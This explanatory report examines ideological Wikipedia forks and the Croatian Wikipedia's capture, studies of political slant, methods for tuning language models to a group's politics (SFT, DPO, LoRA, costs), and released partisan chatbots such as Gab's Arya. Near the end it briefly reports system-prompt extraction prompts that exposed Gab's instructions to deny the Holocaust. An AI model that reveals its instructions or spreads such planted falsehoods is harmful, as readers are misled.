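Articles could become more neutral because partisan editors soften their views or contribute less. *Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators* (Greenstein, Gu and Zhu, 2016) found some evidence of softening. Experienced editors' contributions became less slanted over time, and the most extreme of these editors changed the most. In Digitopoly's *Wikipedia and Political Discourse* (2016), Greenstein puts the sample at over 70,000 articles and two million registered contributors.

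In the later version of the study, *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd*, articles became more moderate mostly because biased contributors did less of the editing, and only slightly because those contributors changed how they wrote. Changes in who took part accounted for 80–90% of the shift.

The researchers also found that people tend to edit articles whose slant is the opposite of their own. That supports the idea that opponents correct each other, but it casts doubt on the method of Shi and colleagues, who treated writing about conservatism as a sign of being conservative. *Wikipedia and Westminster* (2020), a study of pages about British members of parliament, found that some editors work mainly on one party's politicians. This doesn't show which party they favor, because an editor may specialize in Conservative politicians out of either admiration or dislike.

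If most of the moderation comes from partisans contributing less, then some departures must improve Wikipedia. Steinsson (2024) makes a similar argument about the site as a whole in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*. He argues that editors who lost early disputes over how to interpret Wikipedia's rules became discouraged and left, including supporters of fringe ideas, and that the encyclopedia became more reliable as they did.

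The most serious complication for the proposed mechanism is that an encyclopedia benefits from people who catch real errors, not from disagreement as such. It may be better off without someone who insists that homeopathy works. But editors on both sides of a split tend to think that the people who left were the cranks. Partisans who would have gradually lost interest in Wikipedia may also become the most active members of a fork, although these studies did not follow anyone to another site.

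### Errors at Conservapedia and Metapedia

Trokhymovych and colleagues note that Conservapedia calls itself fundamentalist Christian as well as conservative. Some of its plainest errors are about science. It treats evolution as a doubtful theory and young-earth creationism as a serious alternative. It also rejects Einstein's theory of relativity, and its page of "counterexamples" includes a miracle from the Gospel of John in which Jesus heals a boy at a distance. Physicists have confirmed relativity in a century of experiments, and satellite navigation depends on corrections calculated from it.

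The error about relativity is better evidence for the mechanism than the error about evolution. A site for creationists will reject evolution whoever edits it, but most American conservatives don't object to relativity. The hostility to relativity seems to owe more to Schlafly, the site's founder, than to the movement he speaks for. On a site with more physicists, or with more people able to overrule him, the page might not have lasted.

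Schlafly also challenged the biologist Richard Lenski directly. In 2008, Lenski and two colleagues reported that after more than 30,000 generations, bacteria in his laboratory had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. Schlafly wrote to ask for the data, and Lenski referred him to the paper. When Schlafly demanded the underlying data, Lenski replied at length that the evidence included the living bacteria, which he offered to share with qualified scientists who had the facilities to handle them. Conservapedia published the correspondence, so its editors could read an expert's explanation, but an outsider's correction improves an article only if the people who control the page accept it.

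Metapedia's errors about the Holocaust are much graver. It presents Holocaust denial as a legitimate school of history called "revisionism" and casts doubt on the gas chambers and the number of Jews the Nazis murdered. White nationalists founded the site to promote such views, so the loss of dissenting editors is hardly needed to explain them. The lack of opponents at most helps explain why the claims remain.

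These examples show that serious falsehoods can survive on a like-minded site, but not how common they are, because critics pick the pages with the most glaring errors. In 2005, the journal Nature had experts compare matched articles from Wikipedia and Britannica without knowing which was which. There seems to be no broad study of that kind comparing these sites with Wikipedia, so any claim about their overall error rate is guesswork.

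### The capture of the Croatian Wikipedia

The Croatian Wikipedia lost its dissenters without anybody copying an encyclopedia or founding a new one. A nationalist group controlled it from at least 2011 until 2020. For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) interviewed 15 people to learn why this happened to the Croatian edition but not the Serbian one. The two editions are similar in age, language and culture. Each had readers on about four million devices a month, so both were attractive targets.

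The Croatian article on Jasenovac shows the effect on accuracy. Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled the Nazi puppet state of Croatia and massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave denialists' low estimates of the number of victims as much weight as historians' figures.

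According to the interviewees, the founding editors largely withdrew between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. One became practically the only active "bureaucrat", a volunteer who can appoint administrators. Another installed friendly administrators and two "checkusers", who can see the technical data that exposes fake accounts. One of the checkusers later fabricated this kind of data. The group settled its positions in private chats before presenting them on the site. Few written rules restrained it, and the edition lacked a proper policy on blocking users.

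The administrators used these powers against people who disagreed. One cited a policy against hate speech to block an editor who had pointed out the site's far-right bias. Another former editor recalled that administrators repeatedly deleted additions on LGBT subjects for supposed faults in language or style. Several interviewees said many editors stopped taking part.

The Serbian Wikipedia began by sharing power widely. One of its founders said the early policy was to make anyone who stayed for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. Its community also wrote rules for removing administrators and set conditions on who could vote for them. One editor described the split between liberals and right-wingers as "really like 50-50", and another thought the mix had kept disputes from escalating. But the Serbian edition had its own nationalist problems. An early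 version of its article on the 1995 Srebrenica massacre played down the killings.

Kharazian and colleagues interviewed only five Croatian and four Serbian editors, all in English, and two former administrators said to have played key roles in the capture did not reply. The account of the group's motives therefore comes largely from its opponents. The Serbian edition also averaged 318 active editors a month, against 181 for the Croatian edition, partly because more people speak Serbian. That makes it harder to separate the effect of mixed politics from the effect of having more editors.

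Volunteers had removed many of the Croatian administrators by 2020, and their successors began writing proper rules. One editor said the new administrators welcomed his article on minority languages in Croatia, which would have been "impossible" under the old ones. These changes strengthen the case because the encyclopedia had the same software, language and accumulated text as before, but different people were in charge.

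An encyclopedia's accuracy depends less on whether it was copied than on whether its editors can exclude people who object to their errors. The pages that Ruwiki copied from Wikipedia and left unchanged are as accurate as the originals, while the article on Jasenovac became inaccurate on Wikipedia itself. But the Croatian case doesn't show that losing dissenters is enough to create errors, because the administrators seem to have wanted the false version and to have silenced critics to protect it.

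### Evidence that Wikipedia leans left

People who fork the English Wikipedia also complain that a like-minded majority has driven out or worn down its opponents. There is evidence of a political slant, but not of a capture on the scale of the Croatian Wikipedia's.

*Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024), a report published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, examined how Wikipedia articles refer to public figures and institutions. Rozado assembled 1,628 terms, mainly the names of politicians, judges, journalists and organizations, and drew them mostly from existing lists to avoid picking convenient cases. He then used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to classify whether a sample of the paragraphs containing each term used it positively, neutrally or negatively.

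Rozado found a "mild to moderate" tendency to use the names of right-of-centre figures more negatively than those of left-of-centre figures. This tendency appeared for American presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and for the leaders of Western countries. It was negligible for British members of parliament, and he did not find it for American think tanks. Paragraphs about people on the right also expressed more anger and disgust, while those about people on the left expressed more joy.

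The most detailed reply to the report is Tilman Bayer's review in Wikipedia's newsletter, also titled *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Bayer, 2024). Bayer takes the findings seriously but points out that Rozado didn't compare the model's ratings with those of human experts. Rozado made a simpler check, confirming that words like "prosperity" scored well and words like "corruption" scored badly. Some ratings in the published data are odd. For example, the model rated a paragraph that mostly described a conservative think tank's location, mission and founders as positive towards the group. Random mistakes of this kind would obscure a difference between left and right rather than create one, but a political slant in the model could create one.

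Bayer's more fundamental objection is that Wikipedia defines neutrality as reflecting reliable sources, not as equal sentiment, so its articles should be more critical of one party's politicians if those sources are. An article about a senator convicted of bribery should be more negative than one about a senator who wasn't. Bayer also notes that eight of the ten groups of people and organizations Rozado studied were American, although Wikipedia's editors and readers are international. Wales made a similar point in 2006, when he said that English speakers worldwide are slightly more liberal than Americans.

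Forkers can answer that this only moves the problem to the choice of sources. AllSides, a company that rates the political leanings of news outlets, found that Wikipedia classified 84% of the left-leaning outlets in the company's sample as "generally reliable", and 22 of 29 right-leaning outlets as generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted. Whether this difference is bias depends on how accurate the outlets are, which the count doesn't measure.

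*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), a newer study, avoids some of the problems with Rozado's. It covers 1,394 government members from around the world and uses experts' assessments of their parties on nine issues. Four language models from different companies judged whether each politician's article was neutral. They rated about 70% of Wikipedia's articles as neutral, and the rest as too favourable more often than too harsh.

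On Wikipedia, politicians from parties that support LGBT equality and immigration had somewhat more favourable articles. Whether a party was economically left or right made no significant difference. The effects were small. An increase of one standard deviation in a party's support for LGBT equality raised the rating by 0.077 points on a five-point scale. The nine issues and differences between the judging models together explained about 6% of the variation in ratings, compared with 22% on Grokipedia. The ratings are language models' opinions, which Vlahos and colleagues did not check against human readers.

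The forkers are therefore probably right that Wikipedia leans somewhat towards social liberalism, but the measured lean is much milder than they usually claim. It is unclear whether departing conservatives contributed to it, since neither Rozado nor Vlahos and colleagues studied who had written the articles. Longer-term evidence shows little sign of such an effect. In Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, Greenstein reports that Wikipedia's articles on American politics moved towards neutrality on average as the site grew. He and Zhu traced most of the change to newer articles that were less biased or leaned the other way, and only a little of it to revision. Conservapedia opened during the decade they studied, so any effect of losing editors to it was too small to reverse the trend.

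## How a community tunes a model to its worldview

A group that wants a language model to reflect its outlook chooses an existing model, collects or generates example answers, trains the model on them, tests the result and publishes it. Several research teams have followed these steps with political material since 2022, mostly to find out how easy it is to change a model's politics.

### Choosing a model and collecting examples

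The starting model determines which languages the tuned version can use and most of the information it contains. In pretraining, developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, largely from the web. In post-training, they then train it to answer questions and follow instructions. A community can start with a model from either stage, but one that already answers questions needs less further training.

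The experiments from 2022 to 2024 used models that are now out of date. *CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, with only 124 million parameters. In early 2023 David Rozado, who also measured the slant of Wikipedia's articles, made a conservative model called RightWingGPT through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. OpenAI kept the weights, so Rozado could not run the model elsewhere. Later teams mostly used open-weight models. Jankowski, Gajewski and colleagues trained a left-wing version of Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, on speeches from the Polish parliament (*Model Card for PoliWings/opposing-views-left-wing*).

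Each training example needs a question or instruction as well as an answer, so a speech or social media post has to be adapted first. Jankowski and colleagues put "Speak on the following topic:" in front of each speech. For *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) gathered 250,760 statements by 447 American politicians, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite them as first-person opinions and write neutral questions to match. "Abolish the death penalty" became "I believe the death penalty should be abolished", in answer to a question about the speaker's stance.

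Rozado selected the answers for the first RightWingGPT by hand, drawing partly on opinions common among Republican voters and on writers such as Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman. According to *The Crazy Years*, a discussion on the Scanalyst forum, he then had another OpenAI model rephrase the questions and answers, which brought the total to 5,282 pairs.

Agiza, Mostagir and Reda used the most automated method in *PoliTune* (2024). They took posts from Truth Social, a network popular with conservatives, and from left-leaning Reddit forums. Llama 3 70B, a large open-weight model, discarded the irrelevant posts and wrote an instruction to fit each of the others. For each instruction, it then wrote its own answer from the intended political side and a second from the opposite side.

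The answers were tidier than the posts, but Llama generated them by imitating a conservative or a progressive, using the real posts only as prompts. In one right-leaning example, the approved answer to a question about checking sources recommends the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart, while the answer the model should learn to avoid recommends comparing reputable news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking sites. Plenty of conservatives would object to that as a description of how they think, so a community that lets a model write its examples should read them before using them.

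### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest way to train on such examples is supervised fine-tuning. Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, note that it relies on the same next-token prediction as pretraining, except that the text takes the form of a conversation. A token is a word or part of a word. For a question x and an approved answer made up of the tokens t₁, t₂ … tₙ, the training program computes a loss, which is a measure of how badly the model predicts the answer:

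Loss = −log₂ P(t₁ | x) − log₂ P(t₂ | x, t₁) − … − log₂ P(tₙ | x, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Each P is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the approved answer, given the question and the tokens so far. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. If the second and third probabilities rise to 1/2, the loss falls to 3 bits, and the chance that the model produces exactly this answer rises from 1 in 64 to 1 in 8. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to other examples, and usually goes through the whole set more than once.

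Training a model on the same examples too many times can make it memorize them. Jiang and colleagues trained one GPT-2 model on Republicans' tweets and another on Democrats', with ten passes over the data. When they prompted the models to complete sentences about politicians and social groups, 65% of the tweets the Republican model produced and 70% of those the Democratic model produced already appeared in the training data. Such a model would be less useful to a group that wants new arguments in its own style.

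### Preference optimization

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model what to say but not what to avoid. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses an approved and a rejected answer to each question. The program compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training began. For any answer y, let

gain(y) = ln P(y | x) − ln P₀(y | x)

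where P is the probability of the whole answer under the model in training and P₀ is its probability under the frozen copy. A positive gain means that training has made the answer more likely. The loss is

Loss = −ln σ(β × [gain(approved) − gain(rejected)])

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, the two models are identical, so both gains are 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the gain of the approved answer to 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer to −5. PoliTune uses a β of 0.1, so σ rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. A higher β would reach the same loss with smaller changes in the gains, so it tends to keep the tuned model closer to the original.

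A church could use DPO to train directly against the outlook it objects to, by marking its catechism's answer as preferred and the original model's answer as rejected.

Agiza and colleagues found that their DPO models wrote fuller and better-organized answers than models they trained on raw posts. One of the raw-post models replied to a statement about inflation and unemployment with two short sentences in lower case, while the DPO version gave a structured argument. But the DPO models were also trained on cleaner examples, which may account for most of the improvement.

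### Why training is cheap

Adjusting all of a model's parameters takes a lot of memory, so most of these teams used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method that Edward Hu and colleagues published in 2021. A model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The tuned model then uses

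W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

where r, the rank, is the width of the thin matrices, and α controls the size of the change. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 parameters. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 × 16 parameters and A has 16 × 4,096, which makes 131,072 in total, or 1/128 as many.

The same calculation works for a whole model. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with seven large matrices of various shapes. At rank 16, LoRA adds 1,310,720 trainable parameters to each layer and about 42 million in total, roughly 0.5% of the model's 8 billion.

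LoRA reduces memory use because training normally keeps several extra numbers in memory for every parameter it changes, and LoRA changes only the 42 million. Paschalides and colleagues also compressed the frozen parameters to 4 bits each, so 8 billion of them take up about 4 gigabytes. They could then train on a single Nvidia T4, a modest card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Rozado reported that trialing, training and testing the first RightWingGPT cost under $300 in computing. Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT*, a blog post from the time, reproduces the passage, and his brief for the Manhattan Institute gives the same figure. The figure doesn't include his own time, and choosing the answers by hand was probably the larger expense.

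| Tuned model | Date | Starting model | Training material | Hardware or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommunityLM | 2022 | GPT-2 | 4.76 million tweets for each party | A GTX 1080 gaming card |
| RightWingGPT, first version | 2023 | GPT-3 Davinci | 5,282 pairs of questions and answers | Under $300 |
| RightWingGPT, later version | 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31,848 pieces of text | OpenAI's fine-tuning service |
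| PoliTune, right-leaning | 2024 | Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | 9,000 examples, or 2,800 with approved and rejected answers | One A40 card |
| Models of five positions | 2025 | Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | 2,093 to 6,843 questions and answers per position, plus other tasks | One T4 card |
| PoliWings, left-wing | After April 2025 | Bielik 11B | 10,594 speeches by 51 politicians | Two H100 cards |

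### What the experiments found

Jiang and colleagues wanted to find out what partisans think, not to build a partisan assistant. They classified Twitter users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republicans, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republicans and no Democrats. They then tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each side's tweets. Given the words "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model's most likely next word was "hero" and the Republican model's was "liar".

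For a more systematic test, the researchers had each model complete phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times and used another program to rate how positive the completions were. They compared the ratings with a survey of 3,080 Americans about 30 people and groups. The models' ratings correctly showed which party's supporters felt warmer in 97.33% of cases on average, or about 29 out of 30. Searching the same tweets for surnames and group names and rating the matching tweets did almost as well, with 28 out of 30.

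In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) described a larger RightWingGPT and two companion models, LeftWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT. He tuned RightWingGPT on material from National Review, The American Conservative and conservative authors, and LeftWingGPT on material from The Atlantic, The New Yorker and left-leaning authors. DepolarizingGPT's material came from a think tank that tries to combine the two sides' ideas. The tuning data for all three also included answers generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. On 11 political questionnaires, RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT moved towards their intended sides, and DepolarizingGPT scored closer to the centre.

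Agiza and colleagues also moved models in both directions. They had GPT-4 score answers from 0 for strongly left-leaning to 20 for strongly right-leaning, and the right-leaning models' scores rose towards 20 during training. The test had only five questions, two of them worded identically. The scores also measure how right-wing an answer sounds to GPT-4, not whether a community's members would recognize it as their own. One version of Mistral tuned on left-leaning Reddit posts introduced itself as a libertarian.

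In *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?*, Blumenthal (2024) reports that Kai Chen, Kristina Lerman and colleagues shifted models' politics with as few as 100 examples. GPT-3.5 was more susceptible than Llama 2 7B, and the shift extended to subjects the examples didn't cover.

Tuning a model to the left or right is easier than tuning it to a narrower position within either camp. Paschalides and colleagues tried to tune models to five distinct positions: progressive left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative right. They placed politicians on this scale based on which bills they had co-sponsored in Congress. They first tuned each model towards the left, right or centre, then tuned the left and right versions again towards a narrower position.

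The researchers' main test was the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that scores economic and social views from −10 to +10. When they only instructed the original models to take a position, the progressive versions averaged 2.44 points to the left of the centrist ones on economics. After tuning, the gap was 7.38 points. But the tuned progressive and left-wing versions were only about one point apart, too little to rule out chance.

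In another test, the models decided whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills, and their choices placed them on a scale from 0 (far left) to 1 (far right). The tuned progressive and left-wing versions of Llama 3 scored almost the same, at 0.263 and 0.277, while instructions alone had separated them more, at 0.111 and 0.222. Tuning clearly moves a model towards a broad political camp, but the evidence that it can reproduce a particular faction is weak. Communities usually care about the faction. A generic conservative model wouldn't satisfy traditionalist Catholics or free-market libertarians, even though both may vote Republican.

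The left-wing Bielik shifted less. Jankowski and colleagues tested it on 267 policy statements and scored its bias, with 0 for a perfectly neutral model. The original Bielik already scored 72.42% towards the left and tuning raised this to 82.85%, so most of the tuned model's lean was already present in the original.

### How reliable the political tests are

Nearly all of these results depend on questionnaires written for people. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, examined how much a model's score on the Political Compass depends on how researchers give the test. They tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other details for each model.

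Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and changing the wording of the instructions or the answer labels also affected scores. The researchers worked out the questionnaire's scoring rules by submitting hundreds of random sets of answers. Under those rules, a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", gets 0 on economics and 4.36 points towards authoritarianism on social questions, which a careless tester could mistake for a political conviction.

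Random answers average out at the exact centre. The smallest Gemma model scored there, and its individual answers split between left and right about as evenly as coin tosses. A score near the centre may therefore mean that a model is moderate or that it can't handle the questions. When told to be a centrist, Gemma 3 27B, a capable model, gave milder answers but stayed on the same side on most questions. It chose a "strongly" option on 21% of the economic questions, down from 61%, while the share of its answers on the left fell only from 71% to 64%.

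These findings don't undermine the larger results of the tuning experiments. A gap of 7.38 points is far too big for wording or language to explain, at least if the models in the two studies are similarly sensitive to them. But the gap of about one point between progressives and the ordinary left is not much bigger than the effect of translating the test.

### How deep the change goes

One way to judge the depth of a change is to see whether instructions can undo it. Jankowski and colleagues warn that strong role instructions can largely override their tuning, so a user could probably get conservative speeches out of the left-wing Bielik by asking firmly enough. Ruwiki's readers can't undo its edits this way, because an edited article contains only the text its editors left in it.

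Instructions generally have a strong effect on a model's answers. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec et al., 2026) gave seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, system prompts describing 12 political characters. Across 63,700 answers, the choice of character explained about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. The first two figures are high partly because the researchers chose characters from across the political spectrum. The figure for the choice of model is more informative, because a model that didn't adopt the characters would have raised it.

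This seems to conflict with Paschalides and colleagues' finding that instructions add little to tuning. The most likely explanation is that Bućan and colleagues used newer and much larger models with character descriptions of 70 to 250 words, while Paschalides and colleagues used small models with instructions that mainly named the position. Today, a group that only wants a chatbot to speak in its voice may not need to train a model. Tuning is more useful when the group gives the model away and can't control which instructions other people use.

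Some outlooks are harder to get by instructing a model. When Debevc and colleagues asked models to answer as an authoritarian left-winger, about 74% of the economic answers pointed left, but only 48% of the social answers were authoritarian, excluding the smallest model. A religious group that combines strict social rules with left-wing economics might have the same difficulty, and so might have a better reason to tune a model.

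A second way to judge depth is to trace where a model's original lean comes from. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) measures how well models predict the words of different parties. Its main measure is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss per token and is lower when the model predicts the text better. In the three-token example above, the average loss falls from 2 bits to 1, so the perplexity falls from 4 to 2.

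Lerner and Yvon tested five models before and after post-training, on party programmes and parliamentary debates in 37 languages. They ranked party families from 0 (least predictable) to 4 (most predictable), so equal treatment would give every family a 2. With Llama 3.1 70B, social democrats scored 3.3 and nationalists 0.4 before post-training, and 3.1 and 0.6 afterwards. On texts from the European Parliament, every model's perplexities before and after post-training correlated at 0.97 or higher. They conclude that the unevenness comes from pretraining and that post-training hardly affects it.

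In the European Parliament, the models predicted the large centre-left and centre-right groups better than the greens, the liberals and the radical left, so the pattern isn't simply a preference for the left. Perplexity also measures familiarity, not agreement, so a model can predict a nationalist's speech well and still argue against it. The study used ordinary post-training, which developers don't design to change a model's politics. A more direct test would measure the same perplexities before and after someone deliberately tunes a model towards a party.

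Ceron and colleagues looked for the source in the training data. Few developers publish theirs, but the Allen Institute for AI released all the data behind its model OLMo 2. The researchers took large random samples and had another model label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the main pretraining collection, 4.2% of documents leaned left and 1.5% leaned right. In the data for supervised fine-tuning, the shares were 1.5% and 0.12%. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data had an average correlation of 0.90 with the models' positions, and the correlation was already 0.88 before post-training.

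A correlation over eight issues can't prove that the documents caused the lean, and the program that identified the positions made many mistakes. Still, the correlation fits the perplexity results. Wikipedia and Conservapedia were both in the second, more selective part of the pretraining data, where they were notable sources of documents labelled left-leaning and right-leaning, respectively.

Rozado's older results seemed to point the other way, but he called his results for models without post-training inconclusive. Five such models scored close to the centre, while most of the 24 chatbots he tested leaned left. But the five gave invalid answers 42% of the time on average, and their scores were hard to distinguish from random ones. The finding that random answers land in the centre supports his caution.

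Political tuning is therefore probably fairly shallow. It reliably changes the opinions a model gives when asked, but leaves most of what the model learned in pretraining in place. A conservative group has to work against a lean that a progressive group can build on, as the Polish team did. The old lean may reappear on subjects the group's examples don't cover.

### Publishing and upkeep

A group that has trained a model with LoRA can release only the thin matrices, in a file called an adapter, instead of a complete copy of the model. For the Llama example, the adapter would take up about 84 megabytes. Jankowski and colleagues released theirs on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users download Bielik from its developers, and the software adds the left-wing adapter. It is as though Ruwiki published only its edits and let readers apply them to their own copy of Wikipedia.

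Tuning a model takes few people. Five researchers developed the left-wing Bielik, and three produced PoliTune. Unlike a wiki encyclopedia, a tuned model doesn't need people to block vandals or moderate talk pages.

A tuned model is harder to update than a wiki. If a government falls, one editor can correct the relevant wiki article in a minute, but the model keeps describing the old government until someone retrains it or connects it to a source of current documents. An adapter also fits only the model it was made for, so a group that switches to a better model has to repeat the training, and the same training examples may not work as well. Paschalides and colleagues got better results overall from Mistral than from Llama 3, which was newer and slightly larger.

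How often a group would want to switch base models depends on how quickly other models improve. If the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones by three months, and a group took another three months to tune and test it, the group's chatbot would be about six months behind the closed models at release. It would fall further behind until the group tuned a newer model.

Several leading families of open-weight models, including Qwen and DeepSeek, come from Chinese companies, which is a drawback for a group that distrusts other people's politics. Bućan and colleagues cite evidence that such models censor questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. A group that tuned one of them would inherit this censorship unless its own training changed it.

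The largest open-weight models are also much bigger than the ones these teams tuned, which had at most 11 billion parameters. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, which would take up about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Tuning or running a model that large takes a rack of expensive hardware, so a small group will probably settle for a smaller, weaker one.

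Running a chatbot for the public can cost more than making it. According to Scanalyst, Rozado could afford to train the first RightWingGPT but not to host it for general use, so he offered access to researchers. Encyclopedia forks also have hosting bills, but sending a stored page costs almost nothing, whereas a model has to compute each answer.

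## Partisan chatbots that have been released

Companies, media owners and hobbyists have released partisan chatbots since 2022. They usually disclose much less about their methods than the research teams that tuned models for political experiments. Most of the evidence about the chatbots' answers comes from journalists who asked a few questions. Such tests can show that a chatbot gives a certain answer, but not how often.

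| Chatbot | Maker | Base model | Source of its outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning | GPT-J | Fine-tuning |
| Arya and other Gab characters | Gab, a far-right social network | Unknown | System prompts, possibly also fine-tuning |
| R1 1776 | Perplexity, an American search company | DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning |
| Truth Search AI | Trump Media, using Perplexity's service | Unclear | Restricted retrieval |
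| Enoch | Mike Adams's company Brighteon | Unknown | Probably fine-tuning |
| Uncensored AI | Jason Dick and Troy Weber, entrepreneurs in Nebraska | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gloo's chatbot | Gloo, a faith technology company | Unknown | Unknown |

### Fine-tuned models

Kilcher made GPT-4chan as a stunt. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, on more than three years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum where racist and antisemitic abuse is routine. In 2022 he ran bots that used the model to post thousands of messages there in the board's style before he stopped them. Hugging Face, where he had published the model, then blocked downloads.

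Within a year, 4chan's users were altering models themselves. Meta gave selected people access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week somebody leaked it on 4chan. *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Koblentz-Stenzler, 2024) describes how users of far-right forums shared tutorials on making models without safeguards and recommended finished ones, including GPT-4chan and FreedomGPT.

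GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, reports that some of these users created characters based on stereotypes to mock their opponents, using LLaMA and Character.AI, a commercial chatbot service. One was "Antifa Patty", a vegan obsessed with TikTok who called most prompts racist or capitalist. 8kun, the successor to the forum 8chan, started training a chatbot on its posts, but in early 2024 WIRED found its answers practically incoherent.

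Mike Adams, who runs Natural News, a network of websites that oppose vaccines and promote conspiracy theories, had a much larger collection of text. VICE's *AI chatbots are being programmed to spread conspiracy theories*, which summarizes a report by the Australian outlet Crikey, describes his Neo-LLM as a custom-trained model. Adams calls its training material the largest curated collection of content that search engines and other models tend to omit. Greece Fact Check, also citing Crikey, puts it at over 100,000 Natural News articles.

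Adams later promoted a model called Enoch, and it is unclear how much it shares with Neo-LLM. Brighteon announced that Enoch has 12 billion parameters and that a phone company was selling devices with the model already installed. Enoch runs offline on these devices at five or six tokens a second. The announcement doesn't name a base model, but Adams probably tuned an existing one, because training from scratch is expensive.

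Brighteon advertised Enoch as "trained on reality" and published a sample answer that called climate change a "junk science hoax", but the prompt had asked the model to explain why it was one. The sample shows that Enoch will accept a premise that many mainstream chatbots would dispute. It doesn't show how Enoch would answer a neutral question about whether the climate is changing.

R1 1776 is Perplexity's fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that avoids many questions that are sensitive in China or answers them with the government's position. Perplexity had experts identify about 300 such subjects, collected roughly 40,000 prompts in several languages and trained the model to answer them. It published the weights in February 2025. The name refers to the year of American independence.

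In Perplexity's example, a user asks how Taiwanese independence might affect the share price of the chip company Nvidia. The original model repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan, while R1 1776 discusses the economic risks. Perplexity presented the project as removing censorship, so R1 1776 is partisan only in a loose sense.

### Gab's characters and their instructions

Andrew Torba founded the social network Gab in 2016, and it became popular with conspiracy theorists, Christian nationalists and people whom larger platforms had banned. In January 2023 he complained that every language model he had used had a "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview". A year later Gab released its own chatbots. Gilbert reports in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that users could choose from 91 characters, including Adolf Hitler, Donald Trump and Unabomber Ted Kaczynski.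 They could also create their own.

The default character was Arya. When given prompts designed to expose its system prompt, it listed instructions to believe that the "Holocaust narrative is exaggerated", that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 American election was rigged. The list also included instructions to oppose vaccines and to treat as valid the "great replacement", the conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations through immigration.

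Models sometimes invent instructions when asked to reveal their own, but Arya's other answers were consistent with the list. It told WIRED that Trump had won the 2020 election and that climate change was a scam. The Hitler character and a more generic one called Tay both dismissed the Holocaust as propaganda. Tay was probably named after a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 when users got it to post Nazi slogans.

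Gab's left-leaning characters gave very different answers. Far-Left Helen described Torba as part of a movement that promotes "hate speech, bigotry, and intolerance", and Dakota, a trans activist character, called his views reprehensible. If one model generated all the characters' answers, their instructions must account for most of the political differences between them. But Gab has not disclosed its base model and may have used several.

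*Gab AI* (2025), a report by FCAS, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, states that Gab trained the model on posts from its own network, but also that no public information exists about how Gab trained it. The report also collects replies the chatbot posted on X after July 2025, including one that questioned the death toll of the Holocaust. Torba boasted in 2025 that Arya was the only model to test consistently in the "right-wing quadrant" of the Political Compass, though the way a tester gives the questionnaire can change the score.

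### Chatbots with a restricted set of sources

Truth Search AI is the search assistant on Truth Social, the social network owned by President Trump's media company. The company launched it in August 2025 using Perplexity's AI search service, which customers can limit to websites they choose. A Perplexity spokesman said Truth Social had probably limited its sources, but that Perplexity couldn't see its customers' settings.

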